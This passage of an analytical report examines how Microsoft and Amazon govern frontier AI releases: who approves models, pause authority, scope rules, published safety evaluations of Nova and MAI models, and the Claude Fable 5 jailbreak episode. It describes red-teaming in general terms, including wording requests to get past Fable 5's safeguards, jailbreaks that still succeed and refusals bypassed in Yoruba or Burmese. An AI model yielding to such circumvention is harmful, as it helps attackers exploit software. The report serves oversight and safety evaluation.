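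Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 version of the framework 75% for risk ownership, the highest mark among the twelve companies, because Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. That version has the same clause on Executive Officers. The mark seems generous, since an outsider can't identify the executives, but most of the other companies had hardly assigned ownership at all.

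The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a paper that applies practices from other industries to AI. It recommends making senior managers responsible for particular risks, with a chief risk officer who runs the process and challenges the managers but doesn't make the risk decisions. Microsoft's arrangement is similar, since its executives decide on models and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews the framework. The paper also recommends a senior committee for risk decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft a score of zero on that criterion.

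### Who can order a pause?

Microsoft promises to pause when it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, but it doesn't name anyone who can start or end the pause. The Executive Officers can stop a release by rejecting the recommendation, but that wouldn't necessarily stop further training, and during pre-training they have no recommendation to reject.

Suppose the first screening shows, halfway through pre-training, that a model is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, and the security team doubts that it can protect the weights from theft. Microsoft says that screening at this stage allows for "pause, review, and the application of mitigations", but someone would still have to tell the developers to stop an expensive training run. The testers would know about the problem first but might not have the authority to give that order, and the executives who do have it might not hear about the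 problem, because the framework doesn't say who must tell them about a worrying result at this stage.

The framework is equally unclear about when a pause ends. A pause lasts until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", and someone would have to judge when that had happened, perhaps while competitors were releasing similar models. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their policies for halting development. Four received the highest mark, 50%, and the other eight, including Microsoft, received 25% or less.

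### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The clause on Executive Officers and delegates is the same in both versions, and neither governance section mentions the Council or the Office. The biggest governance change is in scope. In 2025 Microsoft screened any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities" or that it otherwise expected to have them, and any model whose pre-training took more than 10^26 operations. Screening therefore depended heavily on what the developers intended and expected.

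Tying the scope to the laws takes away some of that discretion. If legislators repeal or narrow a law, the scope can also shrink without Microsoft amending the framework. And a model no longer comes into scope just because Microsoft expects it to be highly capable.

Microsoft now reviews the framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. It used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now does so only when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. The lighter screening still takes place every six months, but someone has to judge which changes are material. The framework's change log lists both adjustments, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in Microsoft's transparency report that operational policy didn't change, unless the company was already following the new timetable.

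The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update to the framework before Microsoft adopts it, as under the 2025 version. Microsoft doesn't say whether Crampton can reject an update, or who adopts it after the review. The 2026 version adds a promise to publish material revisions within 30 days of adoption, which is firmer than the old promise to publish updates "where appropriate". But Microsoft could still loosen a threshold on 1 March, approve a model under the new threshold on 10 March and tell the public on 30 March.

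The passage on reporting concerns is longer than before, but the protections are much the same. In both versions, employees can report problems anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. In the 2026 version, Microsoft adds that it encourages employees to speak up and mentions its annual course on business conduct. Over the past year, it also updated its whistleblower policy to address AI concerns. An engineer who believed that Birch's testers had cut corners could report it, but Microsoft doesn't promise to hold the release while it looks into the complaint.

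Both versions also place the framework under board oversight and independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 50% for internal audit, the highest score of the twelve. Auditors could discover, for example, that a delegate had approved a model without the required documents, but they might find out only after the release because they have no part in the approval.

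## Who approves a frontier model at Amazon?

If an Amazon model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds, "senior leadership" has to approve the safeguards before release. Amazon doesn't say who belongs to this group, but the test results must go to the senior vice president over the team that built the model, the Chief Security Officer and "legal counsel". The company-wide responsible-AI programme can see whether teams follow the framework, but Amazon doesn't give it authority to decide on any model. If a model stays below the thresholds, the framework doesn't clearly require any executive to review it.

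### Which version is in force?

The February 2025 text appears to be current. There is no sign of a later version or of a separate document for California's frontier AI law. Amazon promised to "revisit" the framework at least once a year and to update it "as necessary", so the first review was due by February 2026. Amazon could have held that review without changing anything, and it never promised to announce the outcome.

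The lack of a California document isn't necessarily a breach of the law. SB 53 requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The thresholds are revenue of $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amazon easily passes the revenue threshold but may not pass the computing threshold.

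Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, gives a rough idea of how close Amazon's models come to 10^26 operations. It uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, a Chinese report on the launch. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Developers of similar models have typically reported using tens of trillions. However, later rounds of training also count, and Amazon may have trained bigger models that it hasn't released.

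Amazon's models have changed more than its framework. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company began to retire most of the Nova family, including its Premier model, and to concentrate on a single frontier model. The framework doesn't require a model to be called Nova, so it should also apply to Amazon's new model, Ergo. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) describes Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", which makes it hard to argue that it is out of scope.

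### From the test results to the launch

The governance section is less than a page long. In it, Amazon first says it will use the framework "to guide" decisions on development and launch. This is weaker than its basic promise not to deploy a model over a threshold without appropriate safeguards. The stronger promise presumably prevails, since Amazon repeats a version of it in the same section.

The first clause brings in the older responsible-AI programme. Its stated purpose is "Amazon-wide visibility into the expectations, mechanisms, and adherence to the Framework". With that visibility, someone outside a team might notice and complain if the team skipped a required test, but Amazon doesn't say that the programme can delay a launch or that anyone has to answer its complaint. The clause is also in the future tense, and Amazon didn't say in its OECD filing nine months later, in November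 2025, whether it had completed the incorporation.

Before deployment, every frontier model must go through a "maximal capability evaluation" of the most it can do in each dangerous area and a "safeguards evaluation" of whether its protections work. Amazon will review the results "during launch processes", but it doesn't name the reviewer. For a model below the thresholds, this is the only review the governance section clearly requires.

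The same clause bars Amazon from releasing a model "publicly" without safeguards. A narrow reading would let Amazon use the model internally without them. That could matter for the third danger on Amazon's list, the full automation of AI research, because a company could automate its own research with a model it never releases to customers. Elsewhere in the framework, Amazon promises not to "deploy" such a model, without mentioning the public, so the framework could also be read to bar internal use.

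The escalation rule, the most specific part, requires the team that runs the tests to report "any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold" to senior leadership, and the report goes to the three recipients. Taken literally, this means the team must report even a single such result. Amazon warns elsewhere that one evaluation usually can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so this would be a good rule because executives would hear about a possible problem while the testers were still investigating it.

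The testers could also read the rule more loosely, weighing all the evidence first and sending the executives a report only if they concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The testers would then decide whether the executives learned of the evidence at all. Amazon sets no deadline for the report under either reading, although it promises to test models during training as well as before release.

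After receiving the report, senior leadership must review the plan for reducing the risk and the methods for checking that the plan works. It must then approve the safeguards before deployment. Finally, it reviews the results of the safeguards evaluation "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon doesn't explicitly say who makes that decision, but it is presumably senior leadership.

Suppose Amazon builds a model, Cedar, that can help a computer security student find valuable new flaws in banking software and automate attacks that exploit them. The testers report this to the three recipients. Amazon makes the development team responsible for safeguards, so Cedar's developers add a filter that blocks requests for attacks. Senior leadership approves the plan, and testers try to get around the filter. If they reliably succeed, Amazon is committed to not deploying Cedar until it finds a better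 safeguard.

Suppose the testers get through the filter once in every 200 attempts, and the developers think this is good enough but the Chief Security Officer doesn't. The framework requires safeguards that "appropriately mitigate" the risk, and gives "preventing reliable elicitation" as an example. One success in 200 might not count as reliable for a person typing by hand, but a program could make 200 attempts in a few minutes. Amazon has no published rule for settling this disagreement.

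| Person or group | Role under the framework | What Amazon leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Governance Program | Sees the rules and whether teams follow them | Whether it can object to a launch |
| Evaluation team | Tests the model and reports results over a threshold | Whether it is independent of the developers |
| Model development team | Applies safeguards | What happens if the testers find them too weak |
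| Senior vice president for model development | Receives the report | Whether this person also votes |
| Chief Security Officer | Receives the report | Whether this person can veto a release |
| Legal counsel | Receives the report | How senior the lawyer has to be |
| Senior leadership | Approves safeguards and reviews the evidence before the launch decision | Who belongs to it and how it decides |

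Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, for instance in a service card, which is a public document on a model's uses and limits. It doesn't promise to publish the name or rank of whoever approved the launch. Amazon also writes that "we" will make changes to the framework, without specifying who that is, whereas Microsoft requires its Chief Responsible AI Officer to review amendments to its own framework first.

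### Who is "senior leadership"?

In the escalation clause, "senior leadership" seems to mean the three recipients of the testers' report. Amazon says the testers will report to senior leadership, and the next sentence lists who will receive the report. If this reading is right, the executive who runs the team that built Cedar has a say in approving its release. Amazon doesn't say whether the other two recipients could outvote this executive or whether all three must agree.

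It could also mean a larger group of top executives, whom the three recipients would have to inform. The head of model development would then have less influence, although other executives might defer to the person who knows the most about the model. Or the chief executive, Andy Jassy, might decide after hearing from the three. Any of these arrangements could work, and they could lead to different decisions about the same model.

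It makes sense to send the report to the head of model development, because this person can reassign engineers to fix the problem and postpone the launch without asking anyone. A warning system that bypassed them would be slower. The arrangement is a problem only if the same person also helps judge whether the fix is good enough. Amazon could avoid this by letting the executive present the case for release but not vote on it, which the framework neither requires nor prohibits.

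The Chief Security Officer is more independent, because the job is to protect the company rather than to ship models. A security chief should be able to judge whether a model could help someone hack a bank, or whether thieves could steal its weights, but may need outside help to judge whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The framework describes work with specialist firms and academics on such questions, but Amazon involves them only in testing, not in the approval.

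"Legal counsel" could mean Amazon's top lawyer or a staff lawyer assigned to the product. Lawyers can warn the company that a release may break the law, but they don't normally decide whether a lawful release is too dangerous.

Microsoft's "Executive Officers" can delegate their decision to anyone. Amazon's framework doesn't mention delegates, but it may not need to, since "senior leadership" is vague enough that it could include a vice president two levels below Jassy. Unlike Microsoft's approvers, Amazon's don't have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. They only have to be satisfied with the safeguards and the evidence for them.

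The governance section doesn't mention the board of directors, internal audit or a way for employees to challenge a decision. In an appendix on security, Amazon describes a culture in which staff should escalate problems when in doubt and shouldn't be blamed for it. An engineer who thought Cedar's tests were too easy could appeal to that principle, but Amazon presents it as part of its general approach to security and doesn't say that such a complaint would delay a launch.

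### Who holds the named posts?

Two people have led model development since Amazon published the framework. The first was Rohit Prasad, the senior vice president who led the Artificial General Intelligence organisation, which signed Amazon's technical report on Nova Premier. In December 2025 Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving and gave responsibility for the company's models, custom chips and quantum computing to Peter DeSantis, a longtime executive at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

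DeSantis still seemed to be in that position a year later. 金 reported that DeSantis unveiled Ergo at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. If Ergo's testers had found a result over a threshold, one of the three people they had to tell would probably have been the executive preparing to announce the model. This overlap shows why the role of the head of model development needs a clearer definition, though it doesn't mean that DeSantis would have ignored the testers.

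The pressure to release competitive models is unlikely to ease. Herrera (2026) writes in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* that the announcements at the conference showed Amazon still wants to make money from AI beyond supplying infrastructure. Ergo's open weights also make a mistaken approval harder to correct. Amazon can update a filter on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and they can run those copies without the filter. The framework has no separate approval for open-weights releases.

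Steve Schmidt was Amazon's Chief Security Officer when the framework came out. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, has spoken for the company on the safety of other developers' models, but she doesn't automatically receive the report because the framework names the company-wide post rather than hers. The lawyer's identity isn't public, since "legal counsel" isn't a specific post.

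### Amazon's responsible-AI teams

Amazon has a central Responsible AI Governance team and other responsible-AI teams across its businesses. Amazon says in its OECD filing that the central team works with the others "to drive consistent policy review, updates and compliance". The other teams write requirements for "builders", the people who make products, and explain the requirements to them. They also assess the builders' progress "as implementation continues to advance", which suggests that the assessments weren't yet complete everywhere in late 2025.

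These teams measure products against eight aims:

- fairness
- explainability
- privacy and security
- safety
- controllability
- veracity and robustness
- governance
- transparency

This covers much more than frontier risk, and most of the work probably concerns ordinary products. For example, a team might check whether a shopping assistant invents product details or treats some customers worse than others.

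Amazon doesn't say in the filing who leads the central team, how many people work there or who it reports to. It also doesn't describe the team as having the kind of powers over products that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has. The team may have similar powers under internal rules. Its influence could also come from product managers' respect or a senior executive's support, which outsiders can't see.

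AWS has had its own role in evaluating models for years. In an October 2023 statement for the next month's AI safety summit in Britain (published by AGORA as *AI Safety Summit*), Amazon said that AWS used "risk-based approaches" to evaluate its Titan models, which came before Nova. AWS also publishes the service cards, and its Trust & Safety staff look for abuse of the cloud. Some of this work begins only after launch and can reveal weaknesses that the tests missed.

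The people who test Amazon's own frontier models may work closest to the developers. A group called "Amazon Nova Responsible AI" signed *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, the company's account of its tests on that model. The name suggests a team inside the Nova organisation, although it doesn't prove that the team reported to Nova's managers. Testers inside that organisation would know the model well and could influence it early, but their pay and promotion might depend on people who wanted to launch it. Since Amazon has retired most of the Nova models, it is unclear whether the group still exists under that name.

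### Other companies' models on Bedrock

Amazon also sells access to other developers' models through Bedrock, an AWS service. The framework doesn't apply to these models because Amazon didn't develop them. For example, Anthropic designed Claude and most of its safeguards, while AWS decides whether to offer it on Bedrock and on what terms. Amazon hasn't said who gives final approval for these decisions.

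The exclusion matters because other companies' models can be more dangerous than Amazon's own. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and AWS offered it on Bedrock the same day. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An Amazon model with those abilities would almost certainly cross the framework's cyber threshold, and senior leadership would have to approve its safeguards. The framework required no such approval for Fable 5.

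Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. They worded their requests in a way that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Jassy is said to have discussed the problem with US officials.

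According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its findings, and at least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon would not discuss its contacts with the government and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

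The finding may have been less serious than the response suggests. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending their systems would normally ask. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others could check its claim.

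If Anthropic is right, the finding would not have met Amazon's own threshold, which requires "material uplift" beyond what other public research or tools provide. Code that a small, older model can write doesn't meet that standard. Amazon had no published threshold for raising an alarm about another company's model. Whoever decided to call the White House used their own judgment, and Amazon hasn't said who that was.

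The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Herzog then wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, published the day before Fable 5 returned to Bedrock, that Amazon believed the model's protections further reduced the risk of misuse. Amazon's AI Red Team had worked on them with Anthropic. If Fable 5's filters blocked a request, an older, less capable Claude model would answer instead.

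Herzog's post is the closest thing to a public release decision for an outside model. The AWS security chief gave a judgment about safeguards under their own name, which Amazon's framework doesn't require for the company's own models. But Herzog wrote that "we" believed the safeguards worked, and didn't say who had approved the model's return or what would have happened if the Red Team had objected. The post also doesn't mention the Frontier Model Safety Framework.

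Amazon and Anthropic have since begun drafting a scale with Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks more consistently. Anthropic says a jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy to discover. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help companies decide how urgently to respond, but each would still need someone to make the decision.

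Developers can also set conditions that AWS has to apply. Anthropic made Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, a "Covered Model", which brings additional rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available on AWS* (2026). To use it on Bedrock, customers generally have to let AWS keep their prompts and the model's answers for human safety review. AWS does the review itself and doesn't have to share the data with Anthropic. Eligible customers can avoid the retention requirement under separate safeguards that the two companies developed together.

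In November 2025 Amazon told the OECD that Bedrock "does not store or review" customers' prompts or the answers. Less than a year later, AWS was storing and reviewing both for one of the most capable models it sold, an exception made under a safety category that Anthropic had defined.

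## What do released models show about the frameworks in use?

Detailed public records exist for four models: Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. In their accounts of testing and releasing these models, neither company says who gave final approval. Amazon published a verdict on each danger in its framework. Microsoft published many test scores, but apparently no low, medium, high or critical rating for either of its models.

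| Model | Who tested it | Who rated the dangers | Who approved it | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Amazon staff and an outside firm | Outside reviewers for two dangers, Amazon for cyberattacks | No one named | Below all three thresholds, with detailed results |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon staff and the same firm | The same division of work | No one named | Below all three thresholds, with fewer figures |
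| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft staff and unnamed vendors | No rating found | No one named | Benchmark and jailbreak scores |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Microsoft staff and an unnamed outside assessor | No rating found | No one named | Benchmark scores and a summary of the safety tests |

### Nova Premier

Amazon's Nova Responsible AI group published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* in July 2025. The group combined automated benchmarks with expert red-teaming and asked outsiders to review two of the three risks. It concluded that the model was below every threshold and "safe for public release".

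On the weapons benchmarks, Nova Premier scored slightly higher than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on knowledge and much higher on laboratory procedures. It scored 84% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, two percentage points above Nova Pro, and 48% on questions about correcting a faulty lab protocol, compared with Nova Pro's 34%.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked the model 120 questions about biology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each response. The model answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Amazon puts the failure rate on such questions at 61%. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

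That is a closer call than "safe for public release" suggests. Amazon's escalation rule applies only to results over a threshold, so it didn't require the testers to tell senior leadership about this one, though they may have done so anyway. The team deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering number about its own organisation's model.

In the study, Nemesys only scored the model's answers, whereas the "uplift studies" Amazon lists among its methods normally compare what people can do with and without a model. The questions also didn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

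Amazon assessed the model's cyber risk on its own. Its security teams tried to get the model to write malware that could evade detection and to find since-fixed flaws in old versions of open-source software. Amazon also tested the model on 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player hacks a practice system to find hidden text. The model did no better than Nova Pro, despite having more security knowledge.

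In at least one puzzle, a content filter stopped the model before it could finish the attack code. This is good evidence that the filter works, but we can learn little from it about the model's own ability, which is what Amazon's "maximal capability evaluation" should measure. The researchers suggest that safety training, rather than a lack of skill, may explain some of the other failures. If so, the unchanged puzzle score may understate what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

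METR raised a similar concern about the third danger, automated AI research. It rescored the model's attempts at six AI engineering tasks and found that each solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference version. It judged the model below the threshold. But it also looked at simulations in which several copies of the model worked on a research goal, and noted that filters had been running throughout. It recommended repeating some of the tests without them.

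Amazon's automated judges flagged behaviour for review in 56% of these simulated scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon writes that none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold "upon review", but does not say who reviewed it.

### Nova 2 Lite

Amazon announced four Nova 2 models in December 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) covers one of them. Five of its eight authors had worked on the Nova Premier report, and the group still called itself Amazon Nova Responsible AI. The report came out in January, after the model became generally available. Amazon had promised to publish safety information at launch. It may have done so in a shorter document, but outsiders got the full case for the release only afterwards.

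Nemesys ran a much bigger weapons study this time, with nearly 800 participants and all four kinds of weapons. Nemesys concluded that the model was below the overall threshold but gave "meaningful performance uplift" on radiological weapons, because it improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and its monitoring of related topics.

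This is the clearest public example of a test under Amazon's framework leading to a change. Nemesys's verdict may well be right, since the threshold requires "material uplift" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and a better plan is a long way from a working device. But Krishna and colleagues don't publish the size of the effect or describe how Nemesys compared the participants. They write that "we" deployed the new filters, without saying whether this happened before customers got access or whether anyone retested the model afterward.

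Nova 2 Lite scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs, while expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. Nova Premier had scored 30%, but Amazon left that result out of the 2025 report. These scores don't show that either model crossed the threshold, because written answers don't prove that a novice could do the lab work. Still, including Nova Premier's score would have helped readers judge how close it came to the threshold.

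The second report is less informative than the first in other ways too. It lists "multi-agent stress tests" among its methods but gives no results from them, so readers can't tell whether the rise in flagged behaviour continued. It also has no refusal figures to compare with the 61% failure rate.

The cyber tests were more realistic than before. Amazon connected the model to Hack The Box, a service with practice networks that users can attack, and tested it on its own, with extra context, and with human help. The improvement was small and mostly in cloud security, and no outside reviewer checked the result.

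The paper also describes the cyber threshold in two ways. In one passage, the model has to enable a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws. In another, it has to enable "moderately skilled actors" to do so, and this second version matches the framework. The difference could change whether a model is judged to cross the threshold, because a tool that makes a computer security student dangerous may be useless to a complete beginner.

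METR again judged the model to be below the threshold for automated AI research, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon had shared. Amazon also gave METR information about whether the tests badly underestimated the model and how long, at most, the company could have used it internally before release. The length of internal use matters because automated AI research can be dangerous before a model is released, but the report doesn't include the figure.

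In both Nova reports, Amazon claims that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release. But METR's statement on Nova 2 Lite covers only one threshold and does not address weapons, cyberattacks or whether Amazon should release the model. Nemesys reviewed a different danger. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have assessed all three dangers, so Amazon made the overall judgment itself.

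### Later Amazon models

Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other Nova models as these became generally available, but none seems to have followed. The promise may simply have lapsed, since, according to Constantin, Amazon began retiring most of the family, including Omni, six months later.

Ergo, Amazon's new open-weights model, is a more important case. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It did much worse on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, scoring 24.5 to Opus 5.5's 57.5. The Nova 2 Lite results are weak evidence about Ergo, which is far more capable and comes from a different group, Amazon Frontier Model Research.

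No report like those for the Nova models has turned up for Ergo, but Ergo is only days old, and the Nova 2 Lite report also appeared after that model's launch. Amazon responded to Nova 2 Lite's radiological uplift with better filters and monitoring, but it couldn't rely on that remedy for Ergo because those measures wouldn't affect downloaded copies.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, in June 2026 for customers who requested early access. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more than 100 pages long and describes in unusual detail how the company built the model.

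The developers' own red team, which included outside contractors, attacked successive versions of the model in 15 rounds, using more than 2,170 scenarios. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and unnamed vendors then ran their own tests. They found that the model refused some harmful requests in English but answered them in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages. The developers added training data to address this. Successful attacks in the priority categories fell by roughly 22% overall. More than a quarter of the most adaptive jailbreaks still worked on the final model, but results for rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar.

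These tests mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. Microsoft's risk ratings depend on what a model could do if it complied, and the report has very little on that. In the section on independent red-teaming, Microsoft AI writes that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift are "out of scope for this release". Those evaluations seem very similar to the deeper capability assessment in the Frontier Governance Framework. The exclusion might apply only to the independent red team's assignment, but Microsoft AI doesn't report any such evaluation by anyone else.

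Skipping the assessment wouldn't necessarily break the framework's rules, because they may not apply to a model this small. The model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token, and Microsoft AI trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's threshold is 10^26.

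Reinforcement learning makes this less certain. Microsoft AI used up to 4,864 advanced chips in a single run but doesn't report the total computation, so outsiders can't calculate it precisely, though Microsoft's engineers presumably can. If reinforcement learning added a little over 40% to the earlier figure, the model would cross the EU's threshold.

The 2026 change in scope could have made a difference here. Under the 2025 text, Microsoft had to screen any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities". The MAI-Thinking-1 team compares its model with "frontier models" throughout its report, so it might have struggled to argue that this rule didn't apply, even though it also admits that the model "does not lead the field".

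The customer documents add little. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations, and its entry for the acceptable use policy is "The provider has not supplied this information." In August, Microsoft AI opened the model to the public, having previously required people to apply for access. It updated its launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), to announce the change, but did not add a safety evaluation, a risk rating or the name of an approver.

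### Is MAI-Thinking-1 highly autonomous?

Under Microsoft's framework, a model is rated high for autonomy if it can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, correcting complex errors along the way, or if it can complete "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans". A medium rating covers work equivalent to a few hours of human labor.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | MAI-Thinking-1 | Best rival score Microsoft AI lists |
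|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 73.5% | 80.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix harder problems in real software | 52.8% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks through a command line | 46.0% | 75.1% |

Scores of 46% and 53% are hard to describe as "the vast majority" of coding tasks. The case for 73.5% is stronger, but that benchmark consists of software fixes, which are only part of what expert programmers do. The first route to a high rating is even harder to check, because the scores show how many tasks the model completed, not how long each would have taken a person. Microsoft AI advertises the model's ability to recover "from intermediate mistakes", which is relevant to the threshold, but doesn't measure it separately.

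The scores may also understate what the model can do, because Microsoft AI ran it in a simple loop with one or two basic tools. That setup is fine for comparing models, but Microsoft expects testers to make much more effort in a deeper capability assessment.

The results are more informative about the earlier screening stage. Of these three benchmarks, only SWE-Bench Pro clearly met Microsoft's 70% limit for screening tests at the time, and MAI-Thinking-1 scored about six points below the leader on it. That result wouldn't have triggered closer testing under the 2025 definition of "frontier capabilities", but under the 2026 text, whoever reads the scores decides whether it does.

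### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a smaller model for finding and fixing security flaws. It works only inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that scans software with several models, and Microsoft approves each customer individually. According to the model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), Microsoft restricted access because the same skills could help attackers.

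For this model, Microsoft does report tests of dangerous capabilities, at least for cyberattacks. The AI Red Team's assessment began with benchmarks on tasks such as generating malware and developing complete attacks. An automated system then attacked the safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Microsoft's security experts tested the model by hand in realistic workflows, and finally an outside assessor conducted its own review.

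The outside assessor found no problems of "critical" severity, which is a different measure from the framework's critical risk level. Security testers routinely grade individual flaws by severity, and a model can have no critical flaws while still giving attackers considerable help. Microsoft doesn't name the assessor or report whether there were findings one severity level down.

On its own, the model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks. This is reassuring because the framework's high cyber level includes discovering new chains of exploits. But Microsoft tested the release version, which already had its safety training, so the model may have scored zero partly because it refused tasks.

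When MAI-Cyber-1-Flash replaced 80% of the models in the MDASH system, the system's score on CyberGym, a test of analysing real software flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. Microsoft tells testers in its framework to consider setups with multiple agents and helpful tools. Someone therefore had to decide whether to judge the model alone, where it looks fairly weak, or as part of a system that is very good at finding flaws. Microsoft doesn't report who made that choice, or whether anyone considered it under the framework.

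It isn't clear whether the framework applies to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The model uses only 5 billion parameters per token, so its base model is very unlikely to have reached the legal thresholds. Microsoft's one-third rule could still bring it into scope, because it was fine-tuned from another Microsoft model and the rule sets no minimum size for the base model. But Microsoft hasn't published how much computing power it used for either the base model or the fine-tuning.

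### What the missing ratings mean

Microsoft promises in its framework to publish information about a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and "the model's risk classification". For both MAI models, it has published a good deal about capabilities, limitations and evaluations. But the risk classification does not appear in either model card, the launch post or the parts of the technical report on evaluations and red-teaming.

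Microsoft most likely never assigned either model a rating. Each could have fallen outside the framework, or gone through the first screening without showing frontier capabilities. In either case, Microsoft would have had no rating to publish and would not have broken its promise. This explanation fits the estimate of MAI-Thinking-1's computing power and Microsoft AI's remark about dangerous-capability evaluations.

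Microsoft could also have rated the models and kept the results private. Its promise allows it to withhold information that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, but a one-word rating such as "medium" would hardly do either. Microsoft might have published a rating somewhere less obvious, or someone might have overlooked a required step, although there is no evidence of an oversight.

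The companies may have made approval decisions that the documents don't record. Microsoft describes "a central pre-release oversight process" for its AI in the online version of its transparency report, and both of its models presumably went through it. A company can keep careful approval records without including them in a model card, which is mainly for customers. Amazon didn't name an approver for either Nova model, but it never promised to. Both Nova models were below the thresholds in Amazon's framework, so the framework may not have required an executive to approve them.

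Outsiders can't check whether Microsoft applied its framework to either model. They also can't distinguish a model that passed a deeper assessment from one that didn't require it. Microsoft could fix this by stating in one sentence of each model card whether the framework covered the model and, if so, how far the assessment went.

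## What happened when past releases were disputed inside these companies?

Three episodes at Microsoft show more about who can stop a release than routine releases do, because nobody tries to stop those. In 2022 the company reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. In March 2024 an engineer wrote to regulators after failing to persuade Microsoft to withdraw an image generator. A month later, Microsoft researchers published a model without running a required safety test. All three episodes took place before Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, so they are evidence only about the company's earlier arrangements.

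### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the frontier models they worked on closely together. In a statement for Britain's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the board's processes dated from 2021, well before any law required such a review.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Bing. Staff prepared detailed files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on adversarial testing and, where they thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks.

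Microsoft told the British government that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. It described the board without naming the members or explaining what happened if the two companies disagreed.

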